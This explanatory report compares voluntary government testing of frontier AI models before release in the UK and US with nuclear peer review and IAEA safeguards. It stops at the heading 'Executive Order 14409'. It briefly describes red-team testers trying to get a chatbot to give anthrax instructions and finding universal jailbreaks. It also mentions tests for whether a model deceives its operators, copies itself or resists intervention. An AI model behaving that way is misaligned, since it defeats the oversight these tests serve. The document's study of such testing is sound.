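# Voluntary government testing of AI models before release, compared with nuclear peer review and nuclear safeguards

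## The government institutes and the two nuclear models

In voluntary pre-release testing, the developer of an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) model lets a government body examine it before the public can use it. The United Kingdom and the United States each run such a body. Because testing is voluntary, a developer can refuse a test or limit what the testers see. The American body had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models still unreleased, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

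When a government institute tests a model with its developer's agreement, the developer learns about its own product, and the institute's government learns about the models the developer handed over. Allied governments, rival governments and ordinary users have to rely on what those two choose to publish. Nuclear operators and inspectors have faced this problem for much longer. They use two superficially similar practices: reviews that a plant or a state invites, and inspections that check what a state has declared. How much an outsider can learn from AI testing depends on which of the two it resembles.

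### The two institutes

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the British institute to the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the UK government announced in April 2023. The taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November, the month of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the name and put more weight on security risks (techUK, *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda*, 2025). In July 2026 the Prime Minister broke up the institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of British government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

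The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) stated that the institute's first mission was to keep sudden advances in AI from surprising the UK or anyone else. Ministers gave two reasons for doing this work inside government. The leading companies ran most evaluations of the most advanced models themselves, and nobody outside could verify the results. Tests that bear on national security also require very sensitive knowledge that only governments can use. The same document said the institute would not regulate, designate any system "safe", or be responsible for release decisions.

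Today the AI Security Institute says its mission is to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by ...", and adds that it develops and tests mitigations. So its main audience is governments, but companies also benefit. Before it moved to the Cabinet Office, the institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and it listed work with top AI companies on the safety and security of their systems alongside its testing.

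The American body has had three names. The US AI Safety Institute, also announced in November 2023, sat within NIST, the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still inside NIST, a change that NIST (2025) presented as a reform. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). "Super intelligence" is President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) explains.

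The US centre's stated mission is broader than the British one and more openly national. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* designates the centre as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research. The centre signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also assesses the AI systems of adversary countries and represents US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The UK institute's mission includes no counterpart to this last duty, which a French or Indian official would have reason to consider when reading the centre's results, however good the measurements are.

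### What the testers look for

The models being tested are "frontier" models. The countries at the Bletchley summit used the word for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. That standard rises as models improve, so a test result from last year describes a model that is probably no longer at the frontier.

A capability evaluation sets a model tasks and measures what it can do. Araujo and colleagues describe such evaluations as central to the first institutes' work, with cyber, chemical and biological misuse as the standard examples. In one study listed in the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, testers gave seven models access to two purpose-built simulated networks and measured how far each could carry a long, multi-step attack. Other evaluations examine what a model tends to do. In its founding paper, the UK government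 asked for tests of whether a system would deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to human attempts to intervene.

Developers put model protections around these capabilities by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring its use. In a red-team test, testers try to get past those protections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines red-teaming more broadly, as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse, but in practice much of it consists of trying to make a model misbehave. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts in a government building on Parliament Square trying to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. They asked in various ways, and when it declined, they used a custom algorithm.

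Capability evaluations and red-team tests of a model's protections need different versions of the model. If a chatbot refuses every question about anthrax, a capability evaluation cannot show what it knows. This is a good reason for developers to supply the US centre with models whose protections they have reduced or removed, which NIST says they frequently do. A red team testing the protections needs them switched on.

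*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that red-team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and seldom measure what a person could do with it or how far the same person would have got with an ordinary web search. The anthrax team could establish that the protections can be bypassed. Finding out whether this gives a would-be poisoner anything new would take a separate experiment with human participants and a control group.

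Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, treats the significance of a failed attack as a problem in probability, and asks how much one result can shift belief when the testing budget is fixed. In a simple version of the calculation, a model gives a harmful answer with probability *p* on each of *n* independent attempts. The chance that the testers see no harmful answer is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 300 attempts and a failure rate of 1%, that chance is about 5%, so seeing none favours "this model never fails" over "it fails 1% of the time" by roughly 20 to 1. If the failure rate is instead one in 10,000, the chance rises to 97%, and the same result favours "this model never fails" by a factor of only 1.03.

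Kaur finds that the boundary between these two situations falls as 1/*n*, so testers need about ten times as many attempts to rule out failures ten times as rare. Above the boundary, finding no failures is good evidence, stronger than a single reproduced failure would be on the other side. Below it, no passive benchmark of practical size gives the required evidence of safety. A popular model answers many millions of questions, so even a failure rate of one in 10,000 would produce many failures. A report that the institute found nothing therefore means little unless it also gives the number of attempts and the failure rate that many attempts could have detected.

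Most outsiders learn about this testing from a system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, its risks and how it was tested before release. Developers use both their own red teams and outside ones, and summarize the findings in the card. The card may include a few paragraphs on a government's test, written by the developer.

### A test from start to finish

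A typical test starts with an agreement between the developer and the institute, often a standing one that covers more than one model. The developer then gives the institute pre-deployment access, meaning permission to test a model before it goes public. The access terms specify which version the testers get, for how long, with what tools and background information, and what they may later publish. The testers run their capability evaluations, perhaps on a copy without protections, and separately attack the protected version. In the United States, experts from other agencies may take part, and some of the work can be done in classified facilities. The institute then reports privately to the developer, which may fix the problems the testers found, ask for a retest, postpone the release or go ahead as planned. The institute has no power to block the release. The developer usually releases the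 model with its system card. The institutes sometimes publish their own account too, as they did jointly in late 2024 for Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

A developer's consent matters most in the weeks before release, because testers can later use the model as ordinary customers. In July 2026 the two institutes jointly evaluated the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had already released. The results appeared in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Permission to test earlier allows time to act on findings before the public can use the model, and sometimes gives testers access to a version that is never released publicly.

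### Improvement and assurance

In an invitation-based review, experienced people from other nuclear plants or countries visit a power station or national authority that has requested or agreed to the visit, and compare what they see with good practice. They give their findings to the host, which decides what to do about them.

Under nuclear safeguards, a state declares its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the agency's inspectors check the declaration with records, measurements and equipment of their own. The agency reports its conclusions to its member states, some of which may have good reason to doubt that state.

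Nuclear peer review helps an operator improve, while safeguards provide assurance, which is evidence that gives someone who does not trust the examined party good reason for confidence. The same test can serve the first purpose well and the second badly. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that its red-teaming of biological protections with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past a model's protections that work across many different requests. This is useful to the two companies because they can now fix vulnerabilities they had not known about. A foreign ministry would find the same result hard to interpret, because it would not know whether the companies fixed all the vulnerabilities, how many the testers missed, whether the model on sale is the one they tested, or whether there was another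 model they never received.

That last worry concerns completeness, meaning that the examined party declared or submitted everything it should have. Improvement doesn't require completeness, since a review of one reactor benefits that reactor even if the operator keeps the next one closed. Assurance does, because a state could hide a single store of plutonium even if inspectors carefully weighed everything it declared.

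Confidentiality also has different effects in the two cases. Engineers talk more freely about their mistakes to a visitor who will keep them confidential, so a private report probably produces a better review. But it also leaves the outsider with nothing to check. Araujo and colleagues record a related criticism of the early institutes, that their close relationship with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality.

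The British government has wanted both assurance and improvement from the start. In 2023 it complained that nobody outside the companies could verify their evaluations, which was a demand for assurance, and it responded by setting up a body that depends on the companies' cooperation. Both aims still appear in the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), published on 30 November. In it, Burnham calls for an international agreement under which independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks, and offers those developers the UK institute's help with independent evaluation. The companies tend to talk about improvement. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI was exploring new ways to work with outside evaluators to "find and fix security vulnerabilities". All of this is compatible with review by invitation. A sceptic would want developers to be unable to refuse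 a review, or at least would want to be told when one did.

"Safeguards" means different things in the two fields. AI developers and both institutes use the word for the refusals, filters and monitors that keep a model from helping with an attack, which testers then examine. In nuclear affairs it means the IAEA's own system of checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. From here on, "nuclear safeguards" means the IAEA system and "model protections" means the defences around an AI model.

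## How nuclear peer review and nuclear safeguards work

The IAEA reviews nuclear plants by invitation and also inspects nuclear material under treaty. A power station in Slovakia, for example, may host one IAEA team that watches how its staff do maintenance and another that counts its fuel. The two teams work under different rules and report to different people. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), an industry body, also sends reviewers to the station and keeps their findings within its membership.

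### An OSART mission from request to follow-up

The IAEA created its Operational Safety Review Team programme (OSART) in 1982, after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania. By May 2022 its teams had completed 213 missions at 119 plants in 37 countries, according to the IAEA's *Operational Safety Review Team (OSART)*. No country has to request a mission, and use of the service had varied widely. France had hosted 34 missions and Ukraine 14, while the United States, which has more reactors than any other country, had hosted nine and India one.

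A government requests a mission by writing to the head of the IAEA's nuclear safety department 18 to 24 months before it wants the team to arrive. About a year before the mission, the team leader spends two to four days at the plant and agrees the scope with its managers. They also agree how the team will report its results and what part the press will play. They choose from 14 review areas. Ten are standard at an operating plant, including training, maintenance, radiation protection and emergency preparedness. A plant can add others, such as a closer look at how it calculates the probability of accidents. The IAEA (2023) calls OSART a "flexible service" that it can tailor to the host's request. Security is outside the scope, although a reviewer who notices a security problem may mention it to the plant manager. The host normally pays for the review.

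Two IAEA staff members lead the team, which has up to 16 outside experts. Each expert needs at least ten years in the nuclear field, five of them as a supervisor, and nobody on the team may be a national of the host country. Up to three observers join from plants that plan to host their own missions. The host does not pick its examiners, but it appoints a senior employee, the "host plant peer", who sits in on the team's meetings and clears up misunderstandings.

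The plant sends the review team an information package at least a month before the visit, and it usually assesses itself against the IAEA's safety standards before the team arrives. WANO's *Pre-Operational Safety Reviews* (2025) advises operators preparing a new reactor for an IAEA or WANO review to form a dedicated team about 18 months in advance to find and fix weaknesses in every review area. Preparation this thorough probably makes a plant safer before the review begins, but it also gives the plant plenty of time to tidy up. Advance notice hardly matters if the purpose is improvement, though an outsider who wanted to know how the plant normally runs would prefer an unannounced visit.

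The mission lasts three weeks. After a day of training, the team meets the plant's managers and the national regulator and tours the site. For most of the next two weeks, the reviewers read documents, interview staff and watch people work, generally spending more than half of the review period in the plant. Each reviewer records facts, groups similar ones and uses them to identify an underlying "issue". For example, an incomplete checklist in the control room and another in the workshop might lead to an issue about supervision. Plant staff check the observations for accuracy, and the team leader briefs the plant manager every day, so the final meeting should contain few surprises.

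The team makes recommendations, which are improvements the plant should make to meet the IAEA's safety standards, and suggestions, which are other ways the plant could do better. It also records good practices that other plants could copy. The team does not pass or fail the plant. The IAEA describes a mission as a technical exchange between people who do similar work, and stresses that it is neither a regulatory inspection nor an audit against national rules.

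The plant and its regulator may comment on the report before the IAEA finishes it. At first only the IAEA, the operating company and the regulator receive the final version. According to the IAEA's *What happens after an OSART mission?*, this restriction ends after 90 days "unless the host country requests otherwise". Many hosts publish the whole report on their own websites. The IAEA's online calendar lists its reviews and links to the main conclusions of the open reports, so an outsider has some chance of noticing that a mission took place but its report was never released.

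About 18 months later, three to five members of the team return for a week. They judge whether the plant has resolved each issue, made satisfactory progress on it or made insufficient progress. The IAEA analysed the 93 follow-up visits made between 2001 and 2018 and found that plants had resolved or made satisfactory progress on over 97% of the issues.

The 97% figure combines finished repairs with repairs that reviewers only expected the plant to finish in reasonable time. It also covers only plants that invited a team and then hosted a follow-up visit. By May 2022 the IAEA had made 156 follow-up visits for its 213 missions. Part of that gap exists because follow-ups became standard only in 1989 and the latest missions were not yet due for one. The figure is good evidence that operators who ask for advice mostly take it, but it provides very little evidence about operators who don't ask.

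### WANO's reviews among operators

Nuclear plant operators formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) after the 1986 Chernobyl accident showed them that an accident at one plant affects all the others. WANO now covers more than 400 reactor units and has completed over 1,000 peer reviews, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*. Its reviewers come from other members' plants. Governments have no formal part in it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) notes that WANO is not a regulatory body.

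WANO's *Who are our members* describes membership as voluntary, but members take on an obligation to host reviews. WANO reviews each member every four years and follows up two years later, according to its *Peer Review*. The interval was six years until WANO shortened it after the 2011 Fukushima accident, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Building on the past*. Every operating nuclear power plant is represented by a WANO member, so WANO's reviews are in practice harder to avoid than an OSART mission, even though no treaty requires them.

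WANO's review of a new reactor is the nuclear practice most similar to testing an AI model before release. It usually takes place one or two months before the operator first loads fuel, after the plant has run its systems hot without a nuclear reaction. The operator's chief executive requests the review by letter, as a government does for OSART, but WANO lists the review as a membership obligation. Reviewers watch the operating crews on a simulator and check whether the organisation is ready to move from building the plant to running it. They look for "safety significant" gaps, which would threaten nuclear safety if they remained when the operator loaded fuel or started the first chain reaction. WANO tells operators to close these gaps before then and to allow time in the schedule for this.

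WANO's review looks at high-level design information but does not evaluate the plant's design, the Nuclear Plant Journal (2018) reported. The national regulator has to judge the design separately. A reactor also needs a licence to operate, so a new plant could do well in its WANO review and still not get permission to start.

WANO is much stricter than the IAEA about confidentiality. Peter Prozesky, then WANO's chief executive, explained the rules in World Nuclear News' *WANO sees harmonisation as a key goal for nuclear operators*. Every member signs a confidentiality agreement, and an outsider with a legitimate reason to see a report must sign one too. The agreements cover praise as well as criticism. Prozesky argued that secrecy lets WANO be "far more aggressive and forthright" about weak plants, and that staff would hide their shortcomings if reports leaked.

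In June 2012, WANO's president at the time, Vladimir Asmolov, said publicly that it should release its reviews. Jacques Regaldo, also of WANO, answered that "people say things differently when they know what they say is public", as Nuclear Engineering International reported. WANO's governors debated the question at length after Fukushima and decided that WANO would be open about how it works but not about its findings.

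The case for secrecy is plausible, and hospitals and airlines use similar arguments for confidential error reporting. But it is hard to test whether confidential reviewers are more candid, because the confidentiality agreements make it difficult to compare WANO's reports with published OSART reports on the same plants. Prozesky also overstated the contrast with the IAEA when he described it as "required to publicise" its findings, since a host country can keep an OSART report confidential.

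Chief executives still face pressure from their peers, even though reviews are secret. After a review, WANO gives the member's chief executive a rating from 1 to 5, and chief executives share their plants' performance with one another at general meetings closed to outsiders. A bad rating is embarrassing because the others understand exactly what it means. WANO has also begun to collect about 60 performance indicators from every unit each quarter, such as whether maintenance backlogs are growing, so that it can notice a decline between visits. The public sees none of this information. Prozesky hoped that people would gain some confidence from knowing how WANO works, but they would have to trust its method without seeing the results.

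### Declarations, seals and inspections

Nuclear safeguards exist for situations such as a country suspecting its neighbour of making a bomb, where neither kind of review would help much. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to let the IAEA check. Each signs an agreement called comprehensive because it covers all the nuclear material in all of the country's peaceful activities. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists call by its document number, INFCIRC/153, sets out the standard contents.

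The objective of safeguards under INFCIRC/153 is the timely detection of any diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material to weapons or unknown purposes. The risk of early detection is also meant to deter states from diverting material.

In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20% of the isotope uranium-235). For less enriched uranium, the amount is 75 kg of uranium-235, because a bomb-maker would have to enrich it further. These figures allow for losses during manufacture, so they differ from the smallest mass that can sustain a chain reaction.

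What counts as "timely" depends on how fast a state could turn the material into bomb parts. In estimating this conversion time, the IAEA pessimistically assumes that the state has already built the necessary facilities, tested its processes and made the non-nuclear components. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal would take 7 to 10 days. Pure compounds of either would take 1 to 3 weeks, and plutonium still inside used reactor fuel would take 1 to 3 months. Low-enriched uranium would take 3 to 12 months.

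The IAEA has set its timeliness goals so that detection time roughly matches conversion time, a rule that the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes from the agency's glossary. Yearly inspections might therefore catch the diversion of low-enriched uranium in time, but would be far too late for plutonium metal. The IAEA may accept a longer detection time in a state where it has concluded there is no undeclared material or activity.

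The state first declares to the IAEA all the nuclear material its agreement covers, in an initial report due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. It also describes the design of each facility, including where material enters, where it leaves and how the operator measures it. The IAEA uses these descriptions to divide facilities into "material balance areas", which are zones where all material entering or leaving can be measured. A small plant may be a single area.

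After that, operators record every change in their stock of nuclear material, and the state reports the changes to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month. Operators also periodically count or measure all the material physically present, and the state sends the IAEA the resulting balance.

Inspectors then compare the state's reports with the operator's records, and check the records against the material in the plant by counting items, taking duplicate samples for analysis and making measurements with their own equipment. They also put seals on containers to show whether anyone has opened them, and set up cameras where the state has agreed to them. INFCIRC/153 treats accounting as the fundamental measure, with seals and cameras as important complements. Inspectors don't have to measure a whole store of plutonium again if its seal is intact, and a camera can record what happens in the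 months when no inspector is there.

The state has some protection against intrusive inspectors. In routine inspections, they may visit only strategic points listed in advance. They normally give at least 24 hours' notice for the most sensitive material and a week for the rest, though they may make some visits without warning. Routine inspection of a reactor is limited to one-sixth of a person-year annually, or 50 days, since INFCIRC/153 counts a person-year as 300 days. If the IAEA thinks the state's information is inadequate, it can seek a special inspection with wider access, but it has to consult the state first.

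### A material balance with measurement error

The central number in nuclear accounting is "material unaccounted for", usually shortened to MUF. For a given area and period,

MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

Material unaccounted for (MUF) would be zero if measurements were perfect and nothing was lost. A reactor can come close to zero because its fuel arrives in numbered assemblies that inspectors can count. A plant that handles plutonium as powder or liquid has to weigh and sample it, and every measurement has some error.

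Take an imaginary plant that starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg, ships out 790 kg and ends with 106 kg. Its MUF is 100 + 800 − 790 − 106 = 4 kg. That is half a significant quantity, which sounds alarming. Now suppose that the measurements of opening and closing stock each have a standard error of 0.5 kg, and that the plant measures receipts and shipments to within 0.3%, or about 2.4 kg each. If the four errors are independent, the standard error of the MUF is

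√(0.5² + 2.4² + 2.4² + 0.5²) ≈ 3.5 kg.

So 4 kg is a little more than one standard error. If the errors are normally distributed, a plant where no material had been diverted would show a gap at least this large about one year in eight.

Suppose inspectors investigate whenever MUF exceeds 5.7 kg, which would happen by chance 5% of the time if nothing had been removed. If someone removed 8 kg over the year, the inspectors would investigate about three times in four. If the plant's flow were ten times larger with the same percentage errors, the standard error would grow to about 34 kg, and the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate would rise to about 56 kg. Removing 8 kg would then trigger an investigation about 8% of the time, compared with 5% when nothing is removed.

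The IAEA's glossary lists "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for) among the ways a state might conceal a theft at a plant that handles loose material, along with falsified records, dummy fuel assemblies and material borrowed from another site during an inspection. Seals and cameras help because they don't depend on accurate weighing. More frequent material balances also help, since each one covers a smaller flow, but a large plant is still hard to check by accounting alone.

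INFCIRC/153 also requires the IAEA to state the limits of accuracy when it reports the amount of material unaccounted for (MUF). Without those limits, a reader could not tell whether a MUF of zero ruled out the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium or only the loss of five. Kaur's calculation implies that the report of an AI red-team test that finds no failures should also state the test's limits of accuracy.

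### From an inspection to the Security Council

The IAEA gives its detailed results to the state it inspected. INFCIRC/153 forbids the agency to pass on what it learns to other states, organisations or individuals, except that it may give its governing body, the Board of Governors, specific information the Board needs to do its job. The agency publishes summarised data on a state's material only if the Board decides to and the state agrees. Everyone else mainly gets a conclusion, which the IAEA draws each year for the states it inspects and reports in its Safeguards Implementation Report.

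Like peer review, nuclear safeguards keep some information confidential, including commercial secrets. A foreign government cannot check the IAEA's reasoning from the raw measurements, so it relies on a published method and on an inspector that neither it nor the inspected state controls.

When something looks wrong, the Director General, who heads the IAEA, reports to the Board. If the Board decides that the state must act urgently so that inspectors can verify its material, it can call on the state to do so without delay, even while the two sides are still arguing about what the agreement means. If the Board concludes that the inspectors cannot rule out a diversion, it can use the non-compliance procedure in the IAEA's founding Statute and report the case to all member states and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly.

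That test favours the inspectors, because the Board does not have to prove that the state built a bomb, or even that any material is missing. A state that loses its records or locks the inspectors out can be referred to the Security Council because nobody can confirm its innocence. The Board must first give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it, and must consider how much assurance existing measures have provided.

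What happens after inspectors report a problem depends on politics. The IAEA can withdraw technical help and suspend a member's privileges, but it can't force its way into a site. The Security Council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. Even so, other IAEA members learn from the inspectors that something is wrong, which they wouldn't learn from a confidential peer review.

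### Looking for undeclared material

A state's nuclear material accounts can balance even while it enriches uranium at an undeclared site. For the first two decades of comprehensive safeguards agreements, inspectors concentrated on declared material at declared sites. Discoveries in Iraq and North Korea in the early 1990s showed that inspectors must also look for what a state has not declared, as the IAEA acknowledged.

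Comprehensive agreements had always legally covered all the material a state was required to declare, whether or not the state declared it, but inspectors lacked the information and access to find undeclared material. In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to check "not only the correctness but also the completeness" of declarations. In May 1997 its Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a standard text that a state can adopt in addition to its existing agreement.

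The protocol requires a state to declare much more of its nuclear industry, including its uranium mines and ore-processing plants, research connected with the fuel cycle, and exports of certain non-nuclear materials that can help produce plutonium, such as heavy water and very pure graphite. Inspectors gain "complementary access" to more places and can take environmental samples, for example by wiping surfaces for microscopic traces of enriched uranium. The extra information makes cheating harder because a secret programme needs supplies. A state hiding an enrichment plant would also have to explain any missing ore and any related purchases that appear in other states' export records.

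After examining all this, the IAEA can draw its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful activities. To do so, it must have found no sign of diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, or undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. It first drew this conclusion for a state in 1999. For a state with a comprehensive agreement but no protocol, the IAEA concludes only that declared material remained in peaceful use.

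Even the broader conclusion rests on inspectors finding no evidence of undeclared nuclear material or activities. Its value depends on how hard they looked and how likely they were to find a hidden plant if there was one. Nobody can calculate that probability as precisely as the measurement error in a plutonium balance. The IAEA concedes that absolute assurance is impossible and offers "credible assurances" instead. But it does assess whether a state's declarations are complete and report its conclusion, which an OSART team has no reason to do.

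### Where consent comes back in

Nuclear safeguards, like peer review, depend on consent in several ways. A state chooses whether to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and whether to add the Additional Protocol, and its comprehensive safeguards agreement lasts only as long as it stays in the treaty. It can reject an individual inspector, and the IAEA then has to propose another, although repeated refusals go to the agency's Board. After making an arrangement with the IAEA, a state can also withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as submarine propulsion.

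Inspectors also depend on the state to let them in, even when it has signed a safeguards agreement, as Iran has. In February 2026 the IAEA urged Iran to allow inspections at all its nuclear sites and expressed concern that Iran had never let inspectors into its fourth declared enrichment facility, according to Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan* (2026).

The key difference between peer review and safeguards is when the host consents. The host of an OSART mission consents to a single visit, when it feels ready and with a scope it has discussed. A state under a comprehensive safeguards agreement consents in advance, before anyone knows what inspectors will want to see or whether the findings will be embarrassing. If the state later refuses access, the IAEA can report the refusal, as it did in a confidential report to its members about Iran. Other governments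 then know that inspectors were refused entry, even if they may not know what is inside the building.

The United Kingdom and the United States have accepted much less than this. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises both as nuclear-weapon states, along with China, France and Russia, and doesn't require these five to sign comprehensive agreements. Each of the five has a voluntary-offer agreement instead. The state gives the IAEA a list of eligible facilities, and the IAEA selects the ones, or parts of them, where it will apply nuclear safeguards.

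The American agreement grew out of a 1967 complaint that the draft treaty was unfair. Japan and the European Community countries without nuclear weapons objected that it required only states like them to accept nuclear safeguards, according to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*. The United States signed its agreement with the IAEA in 1977, and it took effect in 1980. Inspections at American plants could partly answer the complaint, but they could not show that the United States had no weapons programme, because it was known to have one.

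For 2024, the IAEA concluded that nuclear material in "selected facilities" in the five weapon states had stayed in peaceful activities, or that the states had withdrawn it as their agreements allow, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. This conclusion covers only the facilities that the agency chose from the states' lists, so it does not show that all British or American nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. Anyone proposing an AI counterpart to the IAEA therefore has to decide which of its agreements to copy.

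Peer review can also be compulsory. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty on the safety of civil nuclear power plants, requires its parties to report on how they carry out their duties and to submit those reports to peer review at periodic meetings, where other parties question them (IAEA, 2024). The Convention sets no penalty for a poor result, and the other parties don't send inspectors to check the reports. A mandatory review can therefore still give outsiders little more than a government's own account and its answers to questions.

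### Six questions

An outsider can tell these arrangements apart by asking the same six questions about each, and can also ask them about a government's test of an AI model.

| Question | OSART mission | WANO review | Nuclear safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the examination? | The state, by letter to the IAEA | WANO, under an obligation that comes with voluntary membership; for a new reactor, the operator also sends a request | The IAEA, under an agreement the state has already signed |
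| Who sets its scope? | The IAEA and the host together | WANO's performance objectives, with timing agreed with the operator | The agreement: all material in peaceful activities for most states; for weapon states, facilities the IAEA selects from the state's list |
| Who chooses the examiners? | The IAEA, with nobody of the host's nationality | WANO, mainly from other operators | The IAEA, though the state can object to individuals |
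| What declaration is checked? | None in the accounting sense; the team compares practice with IAEA safety standards | None in the accounting sense; the team compares practice with WANO's standards | The state's nuclear material accounts; where the Additional Protocol applies, also its expanded declaration |
| Who sees the result? | The IAEA, the operator and the regulator; after 90 days anyone, unless the host country objects | The operator and WANO's members; outsiders only if they sign a confidentiality agreement | The inspected state sees the details; the Board receives what it needs; other governments mainly see yearly conclusions |
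| What follows? | Voluntary improvements and a follow-up visit after about 18 months | Improvements, a rating, pressure from other operators and a follow-up after two years | Further inspection or demands from the Board; for non-compliance, a report to the Security Council |

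## Who decides whether a model is tested before release

The nuclear bodies publish their rules for starting an examination. A government that wants an OSART mission can find whom to write to and when in the IAEA's guidelines, and the standard agreement that gives safeguards inspectors their right to visit is also public. The rules for testing AI models are harder to find because they are spread across several voluntary pledges, some agreements known publicly only from press releases, and a US framework that the White House finished in August 2026 and had still not published in September.

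### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to test the security of their AI systems before release, "carried out in part by independent experts". A company could keep this promise by paying a private security firm, without showing the model to any government. The journalists O'Brien and Miller pointed out that the commitments gave no detail about who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Eight more companies made commitments that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

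At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, a group of governments and the leading AI companies agreed that governments should have a part in testing the next generation of models, both before and after release. This agreement was in a statement by the summit's chair. China, the United States and more than two dozen other countries signed a separate declaration on AI risk in general, but fewer governments supported the chair's statement, and China was not among them. The statement set no deadline, named no models, and left the companies to work out access with each government. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not given the UK's AI Safety Institute their newest models before release.

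A month later, at a follow-up summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to explain publicly how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments help to assess the risks of their models. A company could therefore comply by announcing that no government had been involved. The companies also said they would consider the results of evaluations by independent testers, by their home governments, and by other bodies those governments thought appropriate. For an American company, the UK institute might count as an independent tester, but otherwise it would need Washington's approval. The wording therefore already gave a developer's own government some say over whose results the company would consider.

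### Agreements known from press releases

The US AI Safety Institute announced its first agreements with developers, memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. Such memoranda usually record what the two sides intend to do, and often are not legally enforceable. According to the announcement, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release, and it planned to give the companies feedback with its British counterpart. The institute did not publish the memoranda with the announcement, so outsiders could not tell who decides whether a new model is "major", or what happens if a company fails to supply one.

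The British and American governments had also agreed, on paper, to help each other get access to models. The AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* describes an agreement to test advanced models jointly, exchange staff and research, and "share model access".

In May 2026 the US centre, by then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said the centre had renegotiated its existing partnerships to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under "updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Five developers therefore had announced agreements, but they did not include Meta or Amazon, which had made the 2023 commitments.

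According to NIST's announcement, the agreements cover joint research and testing before and after release, and leave room to adapt as the technology changes. The announcement gives much less detail about what they require. NIST wrote that the agreements "enable" government evaluation and support "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that a developer can still refuse testing. But without the text of the agreements, outsiders cannot rule out a firmer promise, such as a duty to offer every model above a certain size for testing.

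The timing of the May announcement may help explain why companies sign. Axios noted that the announcement came a day after reports that the administration was considering new executive action, possibly including government clearance of models before release. A company that expects compulsory review has a good reason to show that voluntary review works. This motive is speculative, but it would also explain why developers usually agree to government requests they are free to refuse.

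The UK institute also receives models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others under voluntary agreements, Sandle reported for Reuters in August 2026. Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, told Sandle that the institute had pre-deployment access to almost every frontier model, and that the government would consider regulation if it seemed a better way to get access. So the minister was satisfied with the voluntary system at the time, mainly because the companies were cooperating.

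### Executive Order 14409

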